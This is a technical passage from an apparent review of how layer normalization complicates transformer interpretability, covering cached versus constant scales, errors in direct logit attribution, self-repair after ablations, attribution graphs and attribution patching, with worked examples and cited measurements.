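Heimersheim and Turner trace much of the growth to the weights. The norms of the $W_{OV}$ matrices rose at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the MLPs between layers 30 and 43 gave exponentially growing outputs even for random inputs of fixed size. Those random inputs are an imperfect stand-in for real ones, because they activated about four times as many neurons. Their favoured explanation is that overwriting is easier than erasing. To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer must write exactly $-v$, but it receives $v/\sigma$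 and would need the value of $\sigma$ to get the size right. It can write something slightly larger than everything before it without that value. They present this as a guess, and it has exceptions. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream shrinks over part of its depth. Heimersheim and Turner suggest this could happen if those models manage to predict the scale.

In larger models, the outputs of late layers don't grow in proportion to the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each layer's output with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems. The relative size dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. The outputs also changed direction at the same point, from partly opposing the existing stream in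 much of the first half, which looks like erasure, to partly aligning with it in the second. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar late decline and alignment on a relational reasoning task, though the trend in direction was reversed in the small model Phi-1.

A layer that rotates the residual stream only slightly can still matter to the prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a single layer in the second half of the model, the layers after it computed nearly the same things as before, but the prediction for the current token changed as much as when they skipped an early layer. Ranking components by how far they rotate the stream would underrate these second-half layers.

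Figliolia and Millidge tested whether the dilution harms performance. Their architecture stores the stream's length and direction separately and rescales each write so that its effect doesn't depend on that length. They trained models of 18 to 40 layers with equal parameter counts. The new design had a lower loss at every depth, and its advantage grew with depth. In the ordinary models, the total turning per token levelled off as layers were added, but in the new ones it kept rising roughly in proportion to depth. The design also removes the part of each write parallel to the stream and adds a learned gate, so the lower loss can't be attributed to the absence of dilution alone.

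### Updates as rotations

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* goes further and fixes the length of the stream altogether. Zhang and colleagues take the part $z$ of a layer's output that is perpendicular to the stream $h$, and turn $h$ towards it by an angle

$$\theta = p\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{p}\Big), \qquad \beta = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size (and $\beta$ here is a ratio of lengths, not LayerNorm's bias). Setting $p = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ gives the turn that plain addition of a perpendicular write would produce, after which the method shrinks the vector back to its old length. As $p$ grows, the angle approaches $\beta$ itself, which recovers an earlier method called GeoNorm. As $p$ approaches zero, the layer does nothing. Ordinary residual addition and the spherical methods thus differ in how they convert the size of a write into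 an angle, and in whether the extra length accumulates.

Their experiments used GPT-2-style models trained on about 6.5 billion tokens. At 12 layers, the standard pre-norm model was best. At 24 layers on the FineWeb-Edu dataset, the $p = 1$ version reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 16.8, against 19.6 for pre-norm. At 36 layers, the perplexities were 17.0 and 17.6. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because all runs used one random seed and the 24-layer $p = 1$ model did slightly better than the 36-layer one.

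A stream of constant length would have the same root mean square for every token, but the problem for circuit analysis would move to the updates. Each update multiplies the existing stream by $\cos\theta$, which depends on the stream and on the new write, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of layer outputs.

### Measurements in seven models

Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and recorded the vectors before and after every normalization layer. The table gives their averages for the first normalization in each block, with standard deviations for the lengths and the angle to $\mathbf{1}$. The two Llama models use RMSNorm, and the rest use LayerNorm.

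| Model | Length before | Length after | Rotation | Angle to $\mathbf{1}$ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 237 ± 37 | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 30° | 101.5° ± 3.2° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 812 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 49° | 89.6° ± 1.8° |
| Pythia 1.4B | 78 ± 13 | 46.0 ± 1.1 | 12° | 89.9° ± 1.8° |
| GPT-J 6B | 111 ± 30 | 49.4 ± 1.3 | 20° | 88.7° ± 1.7° |
| Pythia 6.9B | 216 ± 25 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 11° | 89.3° ± 1.6° |
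| Llama 2 7B | 44 ± 20 | 26.2 ± 0.6 | 17° | 89.5° ± 0.15° |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 ± 3 | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 20° | 90.0° ± 0.15° |

Gupta and colleagues summarize normalization as reducing the spread of vector lengths 10- to 100-fold, though their own figures range from about 5-fold in Llama 3 to about 155-fold in GPT-Neo. The raw factor is misleading because it doesn't account for changes in average length. GPT-Neo's vectors also become about 120 times shorter, so the spread relative to the average length only falls from 5 to 4 percent. In GPT-2 XL it falls from 16 to 2 percent. The remaining variation comes from the gain and bias, since every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the model applies them.

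Dividing a vector by a positive number can't rotate it, so the rotations that Gupta and colleagues describe as a further effect of normalization aren't part of the nonlinearity that complicates circuit analysis. In the Llama models, the gain causes all of the rotation, because RMSNorm has no mean subtraction or bias. In the LayerNorm models, mean subtraction typically accounts for a degree or two, and for about 11 degrees in GPT-2 XL. The rest comes from the gain and bias, which can be folded into the weights.

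### Is mean subtraction redundant?

In six of the seven models, the vectors were already almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$ before normalization. These six include the Llama models, which never subtract the mean. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, about 4 percent of the vectors' squared length was along $\mathbf{1}$. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant at inference because there is almost nothing to remove.

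An angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence, though. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically lies within a degree or so of perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, and a model can still store something important along a direction that holds little of the stream's length. What matters is how strongly the next layer reads it. Suppose a neuron would normally receive $y$ (leaving out biases), and let $s$ be the sum of its input weights after multiplication by the gain. Skipping the mean subtraction, both in the vector and in the scale, changes the neuron's input to

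$$y\,\sin\theta + s\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the stream and $\mathbf{1}$. The first term is harmless: even at GPT-2 XL's average angle, $\sin\theta$ is 0.98. The second depends on $s$, which has no effect on a LayerNorm model's output, so the training loss doesn't keep it small. With 2,048 weights averaging 0.01, $s$ is about 20, and a stream only 1.8 degrees from perpendicular would shift the neuron's input by about 0.6. The measured angles therefore can't establish that one could simply delete the step from a trained LayerNorm model. Guo and colleagues likewise warn that direct substitution can degrade performance.

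Centring the writing weights first, as in the last section, avoids both changes whatever the angle. So mean subtraction is redundant in a pre-norm transformer for an algebraic reason that doesn't depend on the measurements.

The evidence on whether it helps during training mostly favours Gupta and colleagues. *Peri-LN* (2025) swapped the two normalizations in 400-million-parameter models and found no notable difference in performance. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm.

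Averages over a million tokens also can't rule out rare exceptions. If one token in a thousand sat at 45 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$ and all the others at exactly 90, the average would be 89.96 degrees and the standard deviation 1.4, which would not stand out among the LayerNorm models in the table. The Llama models have a much smaller spread, which allows only about one such token in 90,000. Vector lengths do have rare outliers. The longest vector in GPT-2 XL had length 7,186, about 30 times the average, and the longest in Llama 3 was 45 times the average. These extremes often occur at the first token of a text, where a scale taken from the average token would be badly wrong.

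## Treating the scale as fixed, and the errors this causes

Most circuit analyses handle the remaining division by treating the scale as a fixed number, which researchers call freezing the normalization. Division by a fixed number is linear, so the paths can be analyzed separately again. Researchers use the name for two practices: fixing the scale at its value for a particular token in a particular prompt, and using a single average for all tokens. These fail in different circumstances, so we may learn little about one from whether the other succeeds or fails.

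### Cached scale and constant scale

After folding, a normalization layer computes $x/\sigma(x)$. To use cached scales, an analyst runs the model on a prompt and records the scale at every normalization layer and token position, repeating this for each new prompt. The analyst then replaces each layer with the map $x \mapsto x/s$, where $s$ is the recorded scale. For the vector that the model produced on that prompt, $s$ equals $\sigma(x)$, so the output is exact. The output can be wrong only if someone changes the residual stream, for instance by deleting a component.

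Treating the scale as constant means replacing layer normalization's division by $\sigma(x)$ with the map $x \mapsto x/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is usually an average over a sample of text. The output has the right direction, but its length is off by a factor of $\sigma(x)/\bar\sigma$. If two tokens have scales of 8 and 12 and the constant is 10, the first token's normalized vector is 20 percent too short and the second's is 20 percent too long. The longest vector in GPT-2 XL is about 30 times the average length, so its normalized version would be about 30 times too long. A constant scale is therefore wrong for almost every token, even if nobody has intervened on the model. The advantage is that normalization becomes the same linear map for all text, so the matrix product along a path depends on the prompt only through the attention patterns.

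The wording in papers doesn't always distinguish a cached scale from an averaged one. He et al. treat the standard deviation "as a constant", meaning that it is the same for all the pieces into which they split a given input, so their scale is cached. Heimersheim uses "freezing" for a value averaged over a few prompts, and says three earlier papers on sparse autoencoders and attention heads did this. The quickest way to tell which practice a paper follows is to check whether its divisor differs from token to token.

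### Where researchers use each

Direct logit attribution uses the cached scale of the final normalization. Let $r$ be the final residual vector at some position, with its mean already subtracted, and let $u$ be a token's row of the folded unembedding. A component with output $c$ gets the score $u\cdot c/\sigma(r)$. The scores of all components add up to the token's logit, apart from the folded bias. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies this method to models trained on an in-context learning task and describes the scores as approximately reconstructing the correct token's logit. The cached scale can't cause any gap, because it is exact on the unmodified run, but leaving out a constant such as LayerNorm's bias would produce one.

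Path patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, but only along selected routes through the model, while everything off those routes keeps its original value. If the selected route runs from one head directly to the unembedding, the analyst still has to choose whether the final normalization keeps its old scale or computes a new one from the altered vector. The experiment measures the change in the head's attribution if the scale is kept, but also includes the effect of rescaling everything else in the stream if it is recomputed. Two path patching experiments can therefore give different numbers for the same head.

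Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to trace computation between layers face the same choice. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which ideally have recognizable meanings. To find out which early features activated a later one, a researcher has to carry the sum through a normalization layer. He et al. do this with cached scales in their Othello model and point out that it leaves the computed result unchanged. Their method splits activations up without altering them, so the cached scale remains exact. It is still an open question whether a feature's share of the sum predicts what would happen without that feature.

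Constant scales are more useful to someone who wants a model without any division. Baroni and colleagues use a layer they call FakeLN, which keeps the mean subtraction, gain and bias but replaces the scale with an average. They install it one layer at a time while retraining the model.

### The error in direct logit attribution

The direct effect of a component is the change in a logit when its output disappears from the final residual vector and the scale is recomputed:

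$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{u\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Since $u\cdot r = u\cdot c + u\cdot(r-c)$, the first fraction splits into two. Collecting the terms that contain $r-c$ gives

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot c}{\sigma(r)} + u\cdot(r-c)\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right]$$

Attribution keeps only the first term. The second term is the component's effect on the rest of the stream, which equals the token's score from the rest of the stream multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the scale.

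For example, if the stream is $r = (3, -3, 1, -1)$ and one component of it is $c = (2, -2, 0, 0)$, the scale of $r$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Removing the component leaves $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which has a scale of 1.

| Logit direction $u$ | Logit with $c$ | Logit without $c$ | Direct effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | 0.89 | 2.00 | −1.11 | 0 |
| $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ | 2.68 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.79 |

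In the first row, the component writes nothing along $u$, so its attribution is zero. But it lengthens the stream, which cuts the logit from 2.00 to 0.89. In the second row, the component adds 1.79 to the logit directly but takes away 1.11 by shrinking the contribution from the rest of the stream, so its net effect is less than half its attribution.

The attributions are still calculated correctly. In the second row, the rest of the stream has an attribution of 0.89, and $1.79 + 0.89$ is the full logit of 2.68. Removing the rest would leave $c$ alone, which normalization would stretch to full length, raising the logit to 2.83. The direct effect of the rest is therefore −0.15, and the two direct effects sum to only 0.54, not the full logit. Attribution divides a logit among the components that produced it, whereas a direct effect describes an intervention. Researchers make an error when they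 use the first to predict the second, for example by taking a high attribution to mean that the model would do worse without the component.

### When the error is small

Write $L$ for the token's logit (without the bias), $A$ for the component's attribution and $\rho$ for the ratio $\sigma(r)/\sigma(r-c)$. The formula becomes

$$\text{DE}(c) = A - (\rho-1)(L-A)$$

The error is therefore small if removing the component hardly changes the scale, or if the rest of the stream contributes little to the logit. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the ratio depends only on the component's relative length $a = \lVert c\rVert/\lVert r\rVert$ and its angle $\theta$ to the stream:

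$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 2a\cos\theta + a^2}}$$

Suppose a head's output is 5 percent as long as the stream, and its attribution to a token with a logit of 12 is 0.5. If the output is perpendicular to the stream, the ratio is 0.999 and the direct effect is 0.51, so the attribution is nearly right. If the angle is 60 degrees, the ratio is 1.025 and the direct effect falls to 0.22. The angle matters so much because a small change in the scale is multiplied by a large logit.

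Comparing two tokens often reduces the error. $L$ is then the difference between the tokens' logits, and $A$ is the difference between their attributions. If the model gives the tokens similar logits, the change in scale multiplies only a small number. For a single token, centring the unembedding first removes an offset that all tokens share, whose rescaling would otherwise count towards the error.

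When a component is small enough, the approximation has a small absolute error, but its relative error can still be large. If we shrink $c$ in the example above by a factor of a hundred and keep $u = (1, -1, 0, 0)$, the attribution becomes 0.0179 and the direct effect 0.0018. The attribution is now about ten times the direct effect, up from less than three times. To first order, the attribution and its error both shrink in proportion to $c$. The error comes from the part of $c$ that points along the stream, which attribution counts in full but real normalization cancels. A cached scale therefore gives the correct value at the recorded vector but generally the wrong slope, which is also why gradient methods have to treat normalization with care.

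The error also depends on what replaces the component. If $(0, 0, 2, -2)$ replaces $c$ in the example, the new stream is $(1, -1, 3, -3)$, which has the same scale as the old one. The logit for $u = (1, -1, 0, 0)$ falls from 2.68 to 0.89, a drop of 1.79, exactly as the attribution predicts. Removing $c$ completely lowers the logit by only 0.68. An analyst who swaps one typical output for another may therefore find attribution accurate for a component even when it is badly wrong about the effect of deleting that component.

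### The size of the error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues computed the attribution and the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They computed both for the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large text dataset. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect.

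| Model | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49% | 30–66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39–75% |
| Norm-free model | 0% | 0–0% |

The result for the norm-free model must be zero, because a constant divisor makes the second term of the formula vanish for every input. This zero is still a check on the calculation, and it confirms that the changing scale produces the whole discrepancy in the other two models. The intervals for those models overlap heavily, so the apparent increase after fine-tuning may not be real.

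The average error of 49 percent is a ratio of averages, which Baroni and colleagues chose because they saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect across samples. A single attribution may therefore be off by much more or less than half, and multiplying all attributions by a common factor can't correct them.

Small changes in scale can produce errors of this size. If the rest of the stream gives the correct token a logit of 12, a 1 percent change in the scale moves that logit by 0.12, which is half of a head's direct effect of 0.24. Attributions can be poor even when the stream's length is very stable, because individual heads contribute little compared with the total logit.

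The measurement used one small model and removed each head's output completely. It covers only the final normalization, with the outputs of all other components held fixed. Replacing a head's output with its average, or with its output on other text, would probably have given a smaller error, for the reason given in the swapping example.

### Compensation after an ablation

When an attention head is ablated in the full model, later layers can respond. The output often changes less than the head's attribution would suggest, because other parts of the model partly compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this effect in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They call attribution the "direct effect", since they compute it with the original scale. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's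 own attribution. If ablating a head with an attribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the compensating. But they also found it for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no head or MLP remains downstream. In Pythia, the attention layer and MLP of a block read the same stream in parallel, so the output of a last-layer head goes straight into the final normalization. Only the scale could respond to the ablation. For this case, Rushing and Nanda derive

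$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta A$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the final scales before and after the ablation and $\Delta A$ is the change in the head's attribution at the original scale. If the ablation replaces the head's output with zero, $\Delta A = -A$ and the expression is the direct effect from above with its sign reversed. When the scale falls, the first term amplifies the logit that the rest of the model had already built up.

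The scale does usually fall. From a million tokens, they selected the 2 percent on which one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its highest attribution. The final scale dropped on 91 percent of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, on 99 percent when it was replaced with its average output, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Their explanation is that components which promote the correct token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and a random replacement is unlikely to restore the lost length. Selecting tokens on which the head had a high attribution makes such alignment more common, so these percentages probably overstate how often the scale falls on ordinary tokens.

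Zero ablation can make a useful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda found cases in which zeroing a last-layer head raised the correct token's logit even though the head had a positive attribution to it. A 5 percent drop in the length of the stream is enough to cause this, and they regard such a drop as unsurprising for a last-layer head. With a logit of 12 and an attribution of 0.5, removing the head would subtract $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ and the rescaling would add $12 \times (1/0.95 - 1) \approx 0.63$, for a net gain of 0.1. In GPT-2 Small, zeroing one last-layer head changed the scale much more than the other two ablations did, but for another head all three had similar effects.

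To measure how much of the self-repair came from the scale across layers and models, they added up the changes in attribution of all later heads and MLPs and assigned the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. On each head's top 2 percent of tokens, the scale made up for about 30 percent of the head's original attribution, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as about 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has an attribution of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, the scale contributes 0.3 under the first reading and 0.18 under the second. Their appendix on the calculation supports the first reading.

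Either way, the number is rough. The raw fractions included extreme values, so Rushing and Nanda clipped each token's fraction to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. They warn that the result could partly reflect the scale compensating for more than the whole attribution in 30 percent of cases, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate. The number also covers only the final normalization. If an ablation changes the scale before a later MLP and so changes the MLP's output, their method attributes that change to the MLP.

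### Frozen denominators in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, also use cached scales. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from a simplified copy of the model. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to predict the MLP outputs from a small number of active features, and add its prediction errors back as fixed terms. They then fix all attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values recorded on the prompt. The copy reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. The input to each feature is now a sum with one term for every earlier feature, token embedding or error, and each term becomes an edge in the graph.

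Other researchers have adopted this method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it to Qwen-3 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where computing a graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to an image-generating transformer and likewise freezes only the denominator of each LayerNorm. In models that normalize queries and keys inside the attention heads, fixing the attention patterns means those divisions need no separate treatment.

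The graph has no edges for effects that pass through a scale. In the worked example, $c$ would have an edge of weight zero to the logit in the direction $(0, 0, 1, -1)$, although removing $c$ would more than double that logit. A feature that mainly increased the norm of the residual stream would have weak edges everywhere, so the usual pruning, which drops nodes whose edges give them little influence on the output, would tend to delete it.

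Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the simplified copy predicts the effects of interventions. They made the same change to the stream in both models, at a single token position, and compared how later activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the errors in magnitude could become catastrophic.

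They suspect that the missing denominators cause the errors in magnitude. This is plausible because in the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the divisor, which reduces the effect of the change at every later read. The frozen copy uses a fixed divisor, so this reduction doesn't happen. If the copy overshot by 10 percent per layer, the effect would be about 2.6 times too large after ten layers.

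But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the denominators, because the copy also had a transcoder in place of its MLPs. Attention was fixed in both models, so it can't explain the difference. Larger transcoders gave worse errors in magnitude even though the denominators were treated the same way at every size, so at least part of the problem must involve the transcoder. Recomputing the scales in the copy and changing nothing else would show how much the freezing contributes.

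The same evaluation partly supports using the graphs to judge which features matter. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The ranking of influences is therefore reasonably reliable, but their predicted sizes several layers later are much less so.

### One constant in every layer

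A constant scale can be tested more strictly by installing it in a model and running the model on ordinary text. When Heimersheim replaced the scale with averages in all of GPT-2 Small's normalization layers at once, the model broke and further training didn't repair it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3.1 for the original model on the same kind of text. Even assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of only 10.8.

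The failure probably comes from errors that compound across layers. Normally, if one layer's output is too large, the next normalization scales it back down. With constants, the excess passes into the next layer at full strength, and that layer's output may then be too large as well. A 20 percent excess per block would grow to a factor of about nine over 12 blocks. Tokens with unusually long vectors start far outside the range that the MLPs and attention heads were trained on. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from larger models, they encountered instabilities, which they similarly attribute to a mismatch between the frozen standard deviation and the actual one.

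This result rules out a constant scale as a description of the unmodified GPT-2 Small. It isn't evidence against cached scales, which would leave the loss on every recorded prompt unchanged. It also doesn't show that the model needs the division for anything specific, because suddenly damaging 25 layers can ruin a network that could have adapted to gradual changes.

### The case for freezing

Heimersheim cites earlier observations that the standard deviation of the residual stream varies little between forward passes, except at the first token and at the special tokens that mark the end of a text. This suggested that a constant scale could work, but in the experiment the remaining variation and the exceptional tokens together made the replacement fail without further training. For attribution, the error depends on how much the scale changes when one component is removed, relative to that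 component's own contribution, rather than on how stable the scale is across text. In GPT-2 Small, this error averages half the direct effect.

A second defence is that GPT-2 Small can be retrained to perform almost as well without normalization. Heimersheim infers from this that linearizing the layers probably doesn't hide important behaviour. He concedes in a footnote that the model "absolutely does not work" under linearization without fine-tuning, but he counts its relatively easy adjustment as a good sign. The adjustment is evidence that language modelling at this level doesn't require the division, but it is weaker evidence about the original weights, which may use the scale for something that the retrained weights do differently or no longer do. In the extreme case, entropy neurons act almost entirely through the second term of the error formula, so an analysis with a cached scale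 would assign them almost no effect.

Freezing the scale is easier to defend when a study only needs to rank components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three errors in its scores for attention heads and considers the final rescaling the least severe for heads in early layers. The rescaling is approximately the same for all heads at a given generation step, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. The more serious errors come from later attention heads and MLPs, which can amplify, cancel or transform what an early head wrote. This assessment makes sense for early heads because much of their influence passes through later layers before it reaches the logits.

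The claim about rankings holds for attributions, which all share the divisor $\sigma(r)$, but not for direct effects, because removing each head changes the scale by a different amount. Suppose a token has a logit of 12. One head has an attribution of 0.5 and leaves the scale unchanged when removed, so its direct effect is also 0.5. Another has an attribution of 0.6, but the original scale is 3 percent larger than the scale without it, so its direct effect is only 0.26, which reverses the order of the two heads.

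Such reversals may not matter much for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that one usually only needs to know whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that importance is very unevenly distributed among components. An error of 30 or 50 percent won't exclude a head that contributes ten times as much as the others, but it can wrongly admit or exclude components near the threshold, particularly if the amount of self-repair differs between them.

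They also recommend freezing the scale as a remedy, whereas the usual objection treats it as a source of error. An ablation can produce a residual vector that the model would never produce on any text, so the drop in scale may be a by-product of the intervention. To limit this, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing LayerNorm during the ablation, or using path patching. On this view, attribution isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the recomputed direct effect. The appropriate measure depends on whether the analyst wants to know what the component contributed on this run or what the model would do without it.

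*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares recomputing the root mean square after an ablation with keeping its value from before the ablation. The ablation sets four very large coordinates to zero at the inputs of the full-attention layers in two models. The scores are average accuracies on four tasks that require finding information in a text.

| Model | No deletion | Deletion, scale recomputed | Deletion, scale frozen |
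|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

In the smaller model, freezing the scale removes almost half of the damage, so much of the damage that seemed to come from losing the deleted coordinates came from inflating all the others. In the larger model, the inflation helps on average but does harm on one of the four tasks. The individual task scores behind these averages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task has only 128 questions and that the scores are therefore noisy. Still, the opposite results make it hard to defend either freezing the scale or letting it change as a general default. Freezing the scale can make an ablation look milder or more severe, and an analyst can't tell which without running both versions.

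At the final normalization, calculating both the attribution and the direct effect takes very little compute. Once each component's output has been stored from a forward pass, a direct effect requires one subtraction, one new scale and one product with $u$, with no further pass. There is thus little reason to rely on attribution alone when measuring a single component's effect on the logits. The cached scale is harder to replace in analyses that require contributions to add up or that follow a path through many layers, because each recomputed scale would make the result depend again on all the other components.

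## Gradients and attribution patching through normalization

Recomputing the scale takes little compute for one component at the final normalization, but researchers often want to compare thousands of interventions throughout a model. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these interventions from one backward pass. The estimates depend on the slope of each normalization layer, which is how its output responds to a small change in its input. Using a cached scale generally gives the wrong slope.

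### The slope of the division

A function's Jacobian is the matrix that turns a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output. For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, write $\hat x = Px/\sigma$ for the normalized vector, which has length $\sqrt d$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). A small change $\delta$ in $x$ changes the numerator by $P\delta$ and the scale by $\hat x^\top\delta/d$. By the quotient rule, the output changes by

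$$\frac{P\delta}{\sigma} - \frac{Px}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\hat x^\top\delta}{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(P - \frac{\hat x\hat x^\top}{d}\Big)$$

For RMSNorm, the identity matrix takes the place of $P$.

With a cached scale, the Jacobian would be $P/\sigma$. The extra term $\hat x\hat x^\top/d$ projects onto the direction of the centred stream, so subtracting it removes the part of a change that lies along that direction. That part has no effect because lengthening the stream doesn't alter the normalized vector. A centred change orthogonal to the stream is divided by $\sigma$, as it would be with a cached scale.

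The example from the last section shows how the two linear approximations differ. The stream is $r = (3, -3, 1, -1)$, the component is $c = (2, -2, 0, 0)$ and the logit direction is $u = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. The table shows how much the logit falls.

| Change to the stream | Actual fall | Gradient estimate | Cached-scale estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hundredth of $c$ | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0179 |
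| Remove all of $c$ | 0.68 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| Replace $c$ with $(0, 0, 2, -2)$ | 1.79 | 0.72 | 1.79 |

The gradient estimate is accurate for the tiny change but much too small for both large changes. The estimate that uses the cached scale is accurate only for the swap.

### From activation patching to attribution patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. (It has several other names, including causal tracing, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.) In the indirect-object-identification task, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a bag to someone, so the model should predict "Mary". A corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, which changes the answer to "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation $h$ with its value from the clean prompt, and measures the change in some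 score $f$, typically the difference between the two names' logits:

$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{corr}};\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{clean}}) - f(x_{\text{corr}})$$

Each activation needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching replaces that pass with a first-order estimate:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = \nabla_h f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}})$$

The formula needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every activation in the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that this takes 30,000 times less compute than actually patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends using the method to find promising components, which the researcher can then check with real patches.

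### Why whole residual vectors are difficult

Suppose the patch replaces the entire final residual vector $r$ with $r'$, at an angle $\theta$ to it. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the logit differences before and after, and let $k = \sigma(r')/\sigma(r)$. Since $Jr = 0$, the gradient registers only the part of $r'$ perpendicular to $r$, and the estimate comes to

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = k\,(L' - L\cos\theta)$$

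The true change is $L' - L$. If $r$ and $r'$ have the same length, the estimate is off by $L(1-\cos\theta)$, because the gradient leaves out part of the effect of removing $r$. Suppose the patch moves the logit difference from −3 to 3, a true change of 6. The estimate is 5.4 if the cosine is 0.8, and only 3 if the vectors are perpendicular. If $r'$ points exactly opposite to $r$, the estimate is zero, although every logit difference changes sign.

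The approximation error is smaller for small components. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the Jacobian removes little of a typical change. The error also shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. A change perpendicular to the residual stream vector and equal to it in length raises the scale by 41 percent, but one a tenth as long barely changes it.

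Nanda makes this argument in less algebraic form and calls normalization "a particularly thorny non-linearity". He expected residual-stream patches near the end of the model to work almost perfectly, since the path from there to the logits is nearly linear, and was surprised when normalization made them work poorly. In his experiments on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. The first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so he doubts that a linear approximation makes much sense there.

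He lists five nonlinearities: normalization, the MLP activation function, the attention softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, and the final softmax. The other four can also make the gradient a poor estimate of a patch's effect. If an attention weight is near zero on the corrupted prompt and a patch moves it to one, the gradient on the corrupted prompt gives almost no indication of that change. It is therefore hard to tell from theory alone how much of the observed error comes from normalization.

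### The test in a norm-free model

Baroni and colleagues tested this directly on a version of GPT-2 Small without normalization. They compared it with the original and with a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization. They used 480 indirect-object-identification prompts with varied names, places and objects, each paired with counterparts covering the possible name orderings. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching usually does badly.

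For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the norm-free model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean an improvement. The differences averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Attribution patching was no more accurate without normalization, contrary to what Heimersheim had expected.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the transformer's other nonlinearities. This must be true of the norm-free model, since its scale no longer changes. It is plausible for the original model but doesn't strictly follow. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and the new model's MLPs and attention layers no longer receive inputs of a standard length, so they may now cause more error, replacing the error that normalization caused before. The total error could be unchanged for this reason, or because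 normalization never contributed much.

The test patches only before blocks, so at least one attention layer and one MLP always follow the patch. It leaves out the location after the last block, where the norm-free model is linear up to the logits. Attribution patching on a logit difference would be exact there, while the original model would still have the error derived above. For one small model and one task, the test shows that removing normalization doesn't fix attribution patching over the rest of the network. The MLPs and the softmax are probably the first places to look for better gradient estimates there.

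### Holding the scale fixed in the backward pass

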